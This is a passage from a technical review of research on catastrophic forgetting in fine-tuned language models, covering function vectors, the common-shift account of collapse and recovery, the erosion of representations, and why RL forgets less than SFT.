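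| Model | Before training | After classification | After writing | After the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.2 / 46.6 | 37.7 / 27.0 | 38.9 / 37.1 | 38.8 / 33.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.2 / 52.9 | 43.5 / 48.0 | 36.0 / 40.8 | 45.8 / 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.7 / 56.3 | 45.5 / 47.7 | 40.0 / 40.1 | 40.5 / 43.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.9 / 54.0 | 40.1 / 48.1 | 35.7 / 41.3 | 39.6 / 45.7 |

Each test had only 190 questions, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning to write causes more forgetting than learning to classify. This holds for three of the models, but Llama-2-7B forgot more after learning to classify.

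More broadly, every model lost 5 to 20 points when the prompt contained five examples. After classification training, Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag fell from 59% to 24% with examples, no better than guessing among four endings, but only from 58% to 47% without them. The model could evidently still do much of the task, but the examples now stopped it from doing so. This is loss of access by the simplest of the tests above, although here the ability returns when the prompt gives less help.

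Some losses also reversed during training. While Llama-2-7B learned the writing tasks, its object-counting score fell to 67% of its original value after the second task and rose to 122% two tasks later.

Jiang and colleagues extracted a function vector for each test before training and again after every task, and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They used the same ten heads throughout, so any change in the vector had to come from the heads' outputs. For HellaSwag during the writing sequence, similarity to the original vector explained 87% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.873$). The distance between the old and new weights explained much less of it, as did the similarity of the last layer's activations. For counting objects, where little lasting forgetting occurred, similarity to the original function vector showed no clear relation to accuracy.

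Two interventions tested whether the vectors cause the forgetting. Adding the original HellaSwag vector to the tuned models' activations raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points in one set of runs. In one case, subtracting the vector of the task that a model had just learned raised its HellaSwag accuracy from 39.5% to 49.1%.

Subtracting the new task's vector gives better evidence than adding a function vector, which can also help a model that has forgotten nothing, as it did on several tasks in the original Llama-2-7B. Subtraction supplies no information about the old task, so the improvement must come from an ability that the model still had. Competition between circuits also predicts this improvement. But 49.1% is still well below the 58% or more that all four models scored at the start. The claim that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them is therefore well supported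 for part of the drop in performance but unsettled for the rest.

### A penalty on ten heads

If forgetting comes from drifting function vectors, holding them still during training should prevent it. Jiang and colleagues added two penalties to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) + \sum_{(l,k)\in S} \lVert h^{\text{old}}_{lk}(x) - h_{lk}(x)\rVert^2 + 0.08\,\text{KL}\!\left[P(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{old}+\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

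Here "old" means the model just before it learns the current task. The middle term keeps the outputs of the ten heads in $S$ close to their old values. The last term pulls the model's predictions towards those of the old model with the new task's function vector $\theta$ added. This encourages the model to learn the task through a function it already has.

Classification training cut Llama-2-7B's average score on a wider set of six general tests, with five examples in the prompt, from 54.4 to 27.7. With the penalties, the average was 53.2, and accuracy on the classification tasks rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. The method also helped Llama-3-8B on every sequence, but it was less reliable for Mistral-7B, whose average without examples fell by 2.4 points on the mixed sequence.

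This success doesn't prove that function vectors explain the reduced forgetting, because many constraints that keep a model close to its earlier state also reduce it. Averaging the tuned weights with the original ones raised the score from 27.7 to 44.3. The penalties did better than averaging, but a fairer control would apply the same penalty to ten randomly chosen heads.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

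The clearest evidence that forgotten knowledge can survive comes from facts that return while the model trains on something else. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They gave each group half of the possible answers for each attribute, so people in A came from different cities than people in B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

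In the version with MLP layers, the model recalled nearly all the facts about group A before fine-tuning. Recall fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93%, and then slowly fell to 75%. Palit and colleagues call these phases *collapse*, *recovery* and *erosion*. The training data never mentioned anyone in A again, so the facts that returned must still have been stored during the collapse. Recall of facts about B barely fell during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no collapse, and recall of the old facts fell slowly, reaching 94% after 1,000 steps.

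### One push for every old fact

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores each fact as a link between a *key* (the person and the attribute in question) and an answer. The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share and $e_i$ is a random direction belonging to that fact alone. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In real text, questions about hometowns share most of their wording, so their keys should overlap too. A matrix $W_1$ turns the key into a hidden vector $h_i = W_1 k_i$, a normalisation step rescales that vector to a fixed length, and a second matrix converts it into logits.

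Training on new facts changes $W_1$, which also moves the hidden vectors of old facts. For an old fact $a$ and $n$ new facts $b$, the movement is

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

The left side is the speed and direction in which the old fact's hidden vector moves. On the right, $\delta_b$ is the gradient of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its own hidden vector. It points in the direction that increases the loss, and the minus sign is there because training moves the opposite way. The dot product $k_b \cdot k_a$ measures how much the two keys overlap. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the keys' individual parts contribute very little and the overlap is close to $\alpha$. That leaves $\bar\delta_B$, the average of $\delta_b$ over the new facts.

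The term $-\alpha\bar\delta_B$ is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden vectors move together. Palit and colleagues call this the *common shift*. It is large only if the errors on the new facts point in similar directions. At first they do, because the model spreads its predictions for new people over both halves of the answers, while the right answers all lie in one half. Nearly every error therefore produces a push towards that half. If the right answers came from both halves, these pushes would mostly cancel.

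The equation also explains why the collapse comes before the model has learned the new facts. The error on a single new fact affects its own hidden vector with weight $1/n$, whereas the average error affects every vector with weight $\alpha$. With 128 new facts and $\alpha = 0.5$, as in the main simulations, the average error has 64 times the weight.

### How a shift hides two facts

An invented example shows why the facts survive. Ana comes from Boston and Ben from Denver, and both cities belong to the old half. Lyon stands for the new half. Suppose that the common shift lowers the logits of both old cities by 1 and raises that of Lyon by 4, for Ana and Ben alike:

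| | Boston | Denver | Lyon | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before fine-tuning | 5 | 2 | 1 | Boston |
| Ana, after the shift | 4 | 1 | 5 | Lyon |
| Ben, before fine-tuning | 1 | 4 | 1 | Denver |
| Ben, after the shift | 0 | 3 | 5 | Lyon |

Both answers are now wrong. The probability of "Boston" for Ana has dropped from 94% to 27%, and that of "Denver" for Ben from 91% to 12%. But Boston still leads Denver by 3 for Ana and trails it by 3 for Ben. If we leave out Lyon, each correct answer has a probability of 95% before and after the shift. We can restore both correct answers by undoing the shift, without knowing where either person comes from.

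Removing the shift does not recover knowledge that has eroded. If training also lowers Boston by 2 and raises Denver by 2 for Ana alone, her logits without the shift are 3, 4 and 1, so the model answers "Denver".

The real networks behaved similarly. In a version of the small transformer without MLP layers, recall of group A fell to 12%, but for 86% of the facts the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half.

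### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Normalisation gives every hidden vector the same length, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. If $s$ is the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the length of the individual part, the individual part makes up

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

of the normalised vector's length. This is 1 before the shift begins and 0.71 when $s = \sigma$.

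Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so shrinking them lowers the loss and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, these parts point to the right answers. Shrinking them would then raise the loss, so training reduces the shift. Because the old facts share the same shift, they become readable again.

Palit and colleagues express this as an equation for the size of the shift:

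$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is the advantage that the shared direction gives the right answers over the model's current predictions, averaged over the new facts, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is the same advantage for the individual parts. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the sign of $\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ determines whether the shift grows. At first $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. Later $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is close to zero, because the shared direction can favour the right half but does not distinguish between the answers within it, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ has become positive, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation,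 the equation is $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never returned.

The timing of the collapse in the transformer supports this account. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the collapse's lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned 36–44% of the new facts by then. With fewer new facts, the lowest point came when the model had learned a larger share of them, as it did in the simple network.

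Recovery is incomplete because the overlap between two keys is only approximately $\alpha$. The small deviation from $\alpha$ varies between pairs of facts, so training also moves each old hidden vector differently, and nothing moves it back. When the simple network gave a wrong answer for an old fact, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. Removing the shared direction from every training step prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps recall was 45%, no better than the 51% without this protection. Protecting access did not prevent this erosion, which resembles the slow drift of representations that *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes.

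### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation in the small transformer. They averaged the change in logits over all the old facts about one attribute and subtracted that average from each fact's logits. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall from 53% to 99% in the version with MLP layers. An average over many facts cannot contain one person's hometown, so subtracting it could not have supplied the answers. When they kept only the average change, the collapse was shallower than the real one, so the changes specific to individual facts also contributed to some of the failures.

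In the version without MLP layers, the shift came mostly from changes in what the attention heads output, rather than in which tokens they attend to. Restoring the weights that determine the heads' outputs removed 84% of the shift, while restoring the weights that determine their attention removed 11%.

For a test on a real language model, the researchers used OLMo-2-1B and 422 facts, of which it knew 87% in the format of the test. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people with random attributes or real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to an old fact. From the update to each weight matrix, they then removed the *top singular direction*, the simplest (rank-one) matrix that accounts for as much of the change as possible. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled:

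| New facts | Step | Old facts, tuned model | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 → 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 → 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 → 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 → 66 |

Removing a random matrix of the same size left recall of the old facts unchanged. Removing the top direction also made the model lose many new facts, but it seems to have done more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When the unedited model had learned 34% of the new facts during training on products, it recalled 73% of the old ones. An edited model with the same score on new facts recalled 88% of the old ones.

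Some old facts about invented people returned during training, as in the small transformer, but old facts about real products never did. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and training does not remove it. Removing one direction reversed most of the steady decline, so a curve that only falls is not enough to show that a model has lost its knowledge.

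These results come from one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in more than how predictable their answers are. Ordinary fine-tuning data also rarely exclude the old answers so completely. Palit and colleagues expect recovery to be weaker on real data, although they think the collapse may be more general.

### Whether the explanations describe one process

Kotha, Zheng, Jiang, Palit and their colleagues trace the sudden part of forgetting to something many old questions share, which is why a single repair can restore many answers. They disagree about what that is. Kotha and Jiang think the model infers the wrong task. Zheng and colleagues think it has lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the old task. Palit and colleagues think the task can stay the same, since old and new questions both ask for a hometown, but the model is biased towards the wrong set of answers.

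Two of these accounts, the change in function vectors and the common shift, may describe the same change in activations at different places in the network. A function vector is built from averages, so its change during fine-tuning is an average change in activations. The common shift is also an average change, measured just before the output and produced partly by attention heads. Jiang and colleagues may therefore have measured a common shift at ten heads. If so, adding the original function vector helps because it reverses the shift, whether or not the model had inferred the wrong task.

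Palit and colleagues suggest that their shift may be one form of lost task alignment, but it matches Zheng and colleagues' results less well. Zheng's old and new people drew their attributes from the same pools. With shared pools, Palit's transformer declined only slowly, yet Zheng's network fell to 10%. Zheng's network had learned biographies and questions in separate stages, so some other shared change, perhaps in how it responds to questions, must have caused the fall. Removing the top singular direction from its weight updates would show whether one shared direction was responsible.

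Other forgetting may not involve a common shift. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that lose some of the capacity the network had given them from features that later layers no longer read correctly. Both can occur in one network. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting to the part of the output matrix that scores tokens rarely seen in the new data. Changing one optimiser setting for that matrix during training prevented 39–68% of the forgetting, but editing the affected rows afterwards recovered less than 5%. In Palit and colleagues' simple network, by contrast, the corresponding rows changed by only about 5% during the collapse, and the old facts returned with the tuned output matrix still in place.

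The effect of replaying a few old examples also depends on the setting. When Palit and colleagues included 16 of 128 old facts in the simple network's training, the lowest recall of the remaining facts rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%, so replay mainly protected access. Lanzillotta and colleagues found the reverse in image classifiers, where a few stored images preserved the representations but not the correct outputs. This may be because images of one class share features, so replaying a few can protect the rest, whereas one person's hometown is unrelated to another's.

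## Forgetting in which the representation itself degrades

A low score alone cannot distinguish erosion from loss of access. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe a model's output as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one:

$$q(y) = \beta\, q_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-\beta)\, q_{\text{new}}(y)$$

Loss of access corresponds to a lower $\beta$, and erosion to a change in $q_{\text{old}}$ itself. Suppose only the old behaviour produces the right answer to a question, and it does so 90% of the time when the model uses it. If $\beta$ falls to 0.1, the model is right 9% of the time. It is also right 9% of the time if $\beta$ stays at 0.9 and the old behaviour's accuracy falls to 10%.

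A failed attempt to recover an answer doesn't prove that the representation has degraded either. Stronger evidence comes from measuring the representation during fine-tuning and comparing it with what a lost representation would look like.

### A grammar with known layers

Luo, Lee and colleagues did this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a transformer on sequences from an invented grammar, so they knew exactly what it had to represent. A tiny grammar of the same kind has two hidden symbols, A and B, and three visible tokens:

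| Item | Ways to write it |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | A B, or B A |
| A | x y, or z x |
| B | y y, or z z |

The sequence "x y z z" is A followed by B. A model that has learned the grammar should treat "x y" and "z x" as synonyms, because both stand for A, which must be followed by B.

Suppose the fine-tuning data never contain "z x" or "z z". The model should stop generating them, but if "z x" appears in a prompt, it can still interpret it as A and continue with "y y". If it can no longer do this, the representation of the deleted rule has eroded.

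The main experiment used four layers of rules, 24 symbols and sequences of 16 tokens, with six ways to write each symbol. Fine-tuning kept three of the six at every layer. It added no new rules and did not explicitly penalize using the deleted ones.

The researchers measured writing and reading separately. The *generation probe* has the model write sequences and counts how often they use a deleted rule, which was half the time before fine-tuning. The *representation probe* takes a sequence $x$ and a copy $x'$ in which a deleted synonym replaces a kept one, and compares the model's hidden vectors for the two:

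$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')\big]$$

Here $\hat h$ is a hidden vector with each of its $d$ entries standardised. A value of $q$ near 1 means the model treats the synonyms as the same. To show how low $q$ falls when the meaning changes, the researchers also replaced the symbol with a different one.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

The deleted rules almost vanished from the model's writing early in fine-tuning, starting with the lowest layer. The time this took at layer $\ell$ grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of ways kept, so with $k = 3$ the top layer took about five times as long as the lowest. Rules in higher layers have a weaker statistical link to any one token, so the data give a weaker signal to change them. Luo and colleagues derived this pattern from a simplified linear model, but the derivation is incomplete, because when they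 trained a linearised version of their transformer, it matched the real one only at the lowest layer.

The representation probe stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, then fell at about the same time for all three layers tested. The model's predictions after a context containing deleted rules got worse over the same period, so the change affected what the model could do as well as its hidden vectors.

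In another test, the researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and had it write the second half. After suppression, the model usually continued correctly but wrote almost entirely with kept rules. Including deleted rules in the prompt did not make the model use them again, even though it could still interpret them. Someone who tried only such prompts could have wrongly concluded that the representation was gone. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often no longer fitted the first, as would be expected if the representation had eroded.

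### What halving the learning rate does

The explanation for the two timescales depends on the optimiser, Adam, which rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, most of them cancel and the typical distance is $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to travel a distance $D$ is therefore

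$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time for a change driven by a steady push and quadruples the time for one driven by noise. If suppression took 1,000 steps, it would now take 2,000, and if erosion took 100,000, it would now take 400,000. A lower rate also leaves less random drift for the same amount of suppression. Training at half the rate for twice as many steps produces $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the original drift.

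Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The generation curves coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, and the representation curves did when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. This suggests that a steady push suppresses the deleted rules, while accumulated noise erodes their representations.

They also changed the loss to ignore any token whose logit was already more than 8 below the highest one, which removed most of the remaining push against the deleted rules. The model's use of those rules stopped falling, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

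*Weight decay*, a common training setting, multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. It moves the weights substantially after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 100,000 steps if $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. When this was shorter than the time that noise alone needed, the representations eroded earlier. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$ had the opposite effect:

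$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

A strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run without any replay of old data. The model still lost the old behaviour, and neither setting changed how fast it suppressed the deleted rules, because suppression needs only a small change in the weights.

### How long relearning takes

The researchers measured relearning by training the fine-tuned network on the original grammar until it used deleted rules 45% of the time. By the latest checkpoint, the higher layers had lost most of their head start over a new network, and only the top layer still relearned faster than from scratch.

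But relearning had already begun to slow while the representations were still intact, so the relearning times reflect stronger suppression as well as erosion. They also come from a single run.

### From the grammar to English and French

In a test on natural language, the researchers trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French changed only after about step 100, or about 3.3 million tokens of English.

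The model's vectors for a French sentence and for the same words in shuffled order became more alike, which is evidence of erosion. French context also stopped helping the model predict what came next. Retraining on both languages restored French almost immediately if it began before step 100, but from step 1,000 it took nearly as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English. Fine-tuning on French alone, and repeating the experiment with English and Turkish, gave similar results.

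The delay was much shorter than in the grammar, so erosion could begin within an ordinary fine-tuning run. But the model is tiny by current standards. The researchers varied the learning rate only in the grammar, so noise may not be the cause of erosion in natural language. When they fine-tuned code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to avoid certain formatting styles, they saw the two timescales only in some cases.

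Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches new material, which may overwrite old representations directly. When the researchers replaced all the rules in one layer with new ones, the network lost its ability to predict from that layer and those above it, then slowly relearned the layers in order. Their probe measured how well the network represented the new rules, so it did not show whether the old ones were completely gone.

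### Drift in larger models

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between behaviour and representations in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on maths or programming and measured other behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. During SFT, some of these behaviours deteriorated and then partly recovered, but the models' representations kept moving further from their starting point.

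They also measured the distance between the model's average activations for opposite examples of a concept, such as requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts, and the reduction tracked the change in behaviour. RL left the distances largely unchanged. Averaged over 15 aspects of behaviour, scores changed by 4.96 points after SFT and 1.53 after RL.

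This is weaker evidence of erosion than the grammar results. Two groups of activations can move closer together and remain perfectly distinguishable, and about half of the changes in behaviour after SFT were improvements. Still, it suggests that the training method affects how much of the original model is preserved.

### Distance from the base model's answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer the best-known explanation for why RL often causes less forgetting than SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, training dozens of versions with different settings, and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks, whereas SFT reached similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting.

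Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model's output distribution $\pi$ moves from the base model's distribution $\pi_0$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the KL divergence introduced earlier. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models.

To test the idea under tighter control, they trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions could achieve perfect accuracy. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for several measures of weight change and 52–55% for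 changes in activations.

Two fine-tuned models can both solve a task perfectly but differ in how far they have moved from the base model. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the base model answers "2" with probability 40%, "4" with 20% and an odd digit with 40%. RL rewards both even answers, so it can keep their proportions and raise them to 67% and 33%. SFT on data that label every even digit "4" instead pushes that answer to 100%. The divergence from the base model, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$, is 0.51 for the RL solution and 1.61 for the SFT solution.

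Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution closest to its starting point. The proof measures distance as in this example, with the two distributions in the formula above swapped. This swapped distance predicted forgetting almost as well (93%).

The strongest support comes from experiments that changed the SFT data. SFT forgot less than RL when the small network was trained on labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to the base model. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers the model is trained on, not from the algorithm itself.

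None of this shows whether the old skills eroded or only became inaccessible. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the models internally arranged unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, and found a similarity to the base model of 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. But a changed arrangement can preserve the same information, and they say they lack a mechanistic explanation for why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills.

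In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's mixture model, SFT on new data alone causes loss of access. If the old and new behaviours never produce the same outputs, the training loss contains the term $\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the old behaviour's share of the mixture. This term is smallest when $\beta = 0$, so training drives the old behaviour's share to zero even if the old behaviour is perfect. RL avoids this in their theory, partly because they assume a target distribution that includes the old behaviour.

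### How much depends on the training recipe

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. Removing RL's explicit penalty for moving away from the base model usually made little difference. They attribute RL's advantage to *on-policy* data, meaning answers the model itself generates during training.

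One of their results fits poorly with the distance explanation. They had the base model write answers, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, this one is closest to the base model, so training on it should cause little forgetting. Yet it caused more forgetting than RL did for a similar gain. This may be because repeated training on a fixed sample makes the model fit those particular answers too closely. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the prompts) substantially reduced the forgetting.

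The learning rate may also explain part of the difference. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that some studies of forgetting use a fixed training recipe or choose the learning rate only by the new task's score, and cites work in which smaller rates did less damage for a comparable gain. In the experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, cutting the rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but SFT then fell short of the same new-task score even after ten epochs. Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for SFT on language models, none below 0.00001, so they did not rule out a better balance between new-task gains and forgetting at lower rates.

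The scaling in the grammar suggests why a low learning rate might help. Cutting the rate tenfold would require ten times as many steps for the same push, but would leave only about a third of the random drift. The extra steps are a drawback, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also points out.

Forgetting also depends on where the SFT answers come from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model forgot much less than a Gemma model after SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model, and it beat the RL-trained models on one difficult science test. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that even correct answers can cause forgetting if they also teach a particular style.

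RL can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. As the model improves, the questions it can learn from and the answers it writes both change. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of these changes by saving the successful answers from RL runs and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. A Llama model trained on programming finished an average of 12.4 points below its best earlier accuracy on each question with the original order, and 4.3 points below with shuffling. The data were identical, so their order caused the extra forgetting. Replaying earlier successes reduced the forgetting in both RL and SFT.

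### Whether RL preserves more of the circuit

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used the same base model and science dataset as Shenfeld and colleagues. They learned on–off masks to find each model's circuit, the set of attention heads that mattered. After two epochs, the RL model's circuit contained 72.5% of the heads in the base model's circuit, compared with 59.0% for SFT. The RL model's outputs had nevertheless moved further from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence, so the researchers suggest that preserved circuits may explain retention better than output distance does.

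The evidence for this is weak. The base circuit has 297 heads, or 51.6% of all the heads in the model, so even random circuits would overlap a great deal. The paper also reports a comparison in which the circuits' sizes are known:

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all heads in the circuit | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Base-circuit heads expected in a random set of that size | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Base-circuit heads actually kept | 52% | 68% |

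The SFT circuit kept only 6 points more of the base circuit than chance would predict, and the RL circuit kept about 17 points more. RL still preserved more of the base circuit, but circuit size alone would explain about 5 points of the 16-point gap. The researchers also do not report how much two searches of the same model would agree, and disagreement between searches could account for many of the heads that appear lost.

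A more serious problem is that they located the circuits with chemistry questions from the new task. Nobody located the heads behind the skills that the model forgot, which included common-sense reasoning and following instructions. SFT could change either the chemistry circuit or those heads without affecting the other.

The training procedure is also unclear. According to the methods section, the researchers first trained the SFT model and then refined it with RL. If so, the experiment compares SFT with SFT followed by RL, and the higher overlap would mean that RL restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. But the paper also describes both methods as starting with the base circuit intact, which would not be true of an RL run that began from the SFT model.

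The larger KL divergence does not contradict the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured it on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues define it on the benchmarks for old skills. A model's outputs could change little on science questions and a lot on those benchmarks, or the reverse.

A better experiment would train an SFT model and an RL model from the same base model to the same new-task score, and locate the circuits behind the skills that later decline. Researchers could then try to restore those skills without retraining, for example by removing a shift in activations common to many old questions. If the two models performed equally well after this repair, RL's advantage would be that it keeps old knowledge accessible. If the SFT model still performed worse, and probes trained on the base model also failed more often on it than on the RL model, that would be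 evidence that SFT had damaged the old representations more than RL had.

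## In-context learning compared with fine-tuning

In-context learning and fine-tuning look similar because both use examples of a task to improve a model's performance on it. But in-context learning does not change the weights, so it cannot degrade anything stored in them. How similar the two are depends on whether they use the same components of the model and generalise in the same way. A developer who wants to use both also needs to know whether fine-tuning damages a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

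### The heads behind few-shot answers

Two kinds of attention head seem to support in-context learning. An *induction head* continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ana Lopez" and then "Ana" again, the head attends from the second "Ana" to "Lopez" and makes "Lopez" more likely to come next. The outputs of *function-vector heads* add up to a function vector, which represents the task rather than a token to copy. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the task is to give the opposite, and copying cannot produce "small" because the word does not appear in the prompt.

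Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score a head for induction, they showed the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how strongly the head attended from each repeated token to the one that followed it the first time. They scored heads for function vectors with the shuffled-answer test described earlier. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure.

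The sets of induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But heads that scored high on one measure usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so removing many induction heads also removes some that carry function vectors. To separate the effects, the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks not used to score the heads, with ten examples in each prompt.

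In models with more than a billion weights, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. Earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because they used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models.

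The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for raising the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of these heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps the more complex function-vector mechanism form, much as one strategy helped another in the small transformers whose in-context learning later faded. Removing induction heads during training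 would test this.

### Whether fine-tuning acts on the same heads

Fine-tuning can improve in-context learning by changing only where certain attention heads attend. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts with four labelled examples and a new text to classify. The loss was based on attention from the last token, not on the model's answer. It rewarded attention to examples whose label was also correct for the new text and penalised attention to the others. It applied only to heads that already attended mainly to labels. With 512 training prompts per task, this raised an eight-billion-weight Llama-3 model's average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 66.6% to 80.2%.

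Cho and colleagues call these induction heads, but selected them by their attention to labels in real prompts. Some of them could therefore count as function-vector heads under Yin and Steinhardt's definition, so the two papers may not contradict each other.

Other results also suggest that in-context learning and fine-tuning share components. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the outputs of the heads that carry function vectors, and Gupta and colleagues found that a few dialogue turns in the prompt can have part of the effect of assistant training. None of these studies located the components used for the same task under both kinds of learning. A researcher could fine-tune a model to give opposites without any examples, then remove from the tuned model the heads that carry the "opposite" function vector in the base model. If the tuned model could no longer give opposites,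 both kinds of learning would depend on those heads.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

A stronger claim is that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent carried out in the activations instead of the weights. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) credits Von Oswald and colleagues with proving that a simplified attention layer can perform the same calculation as one training step.

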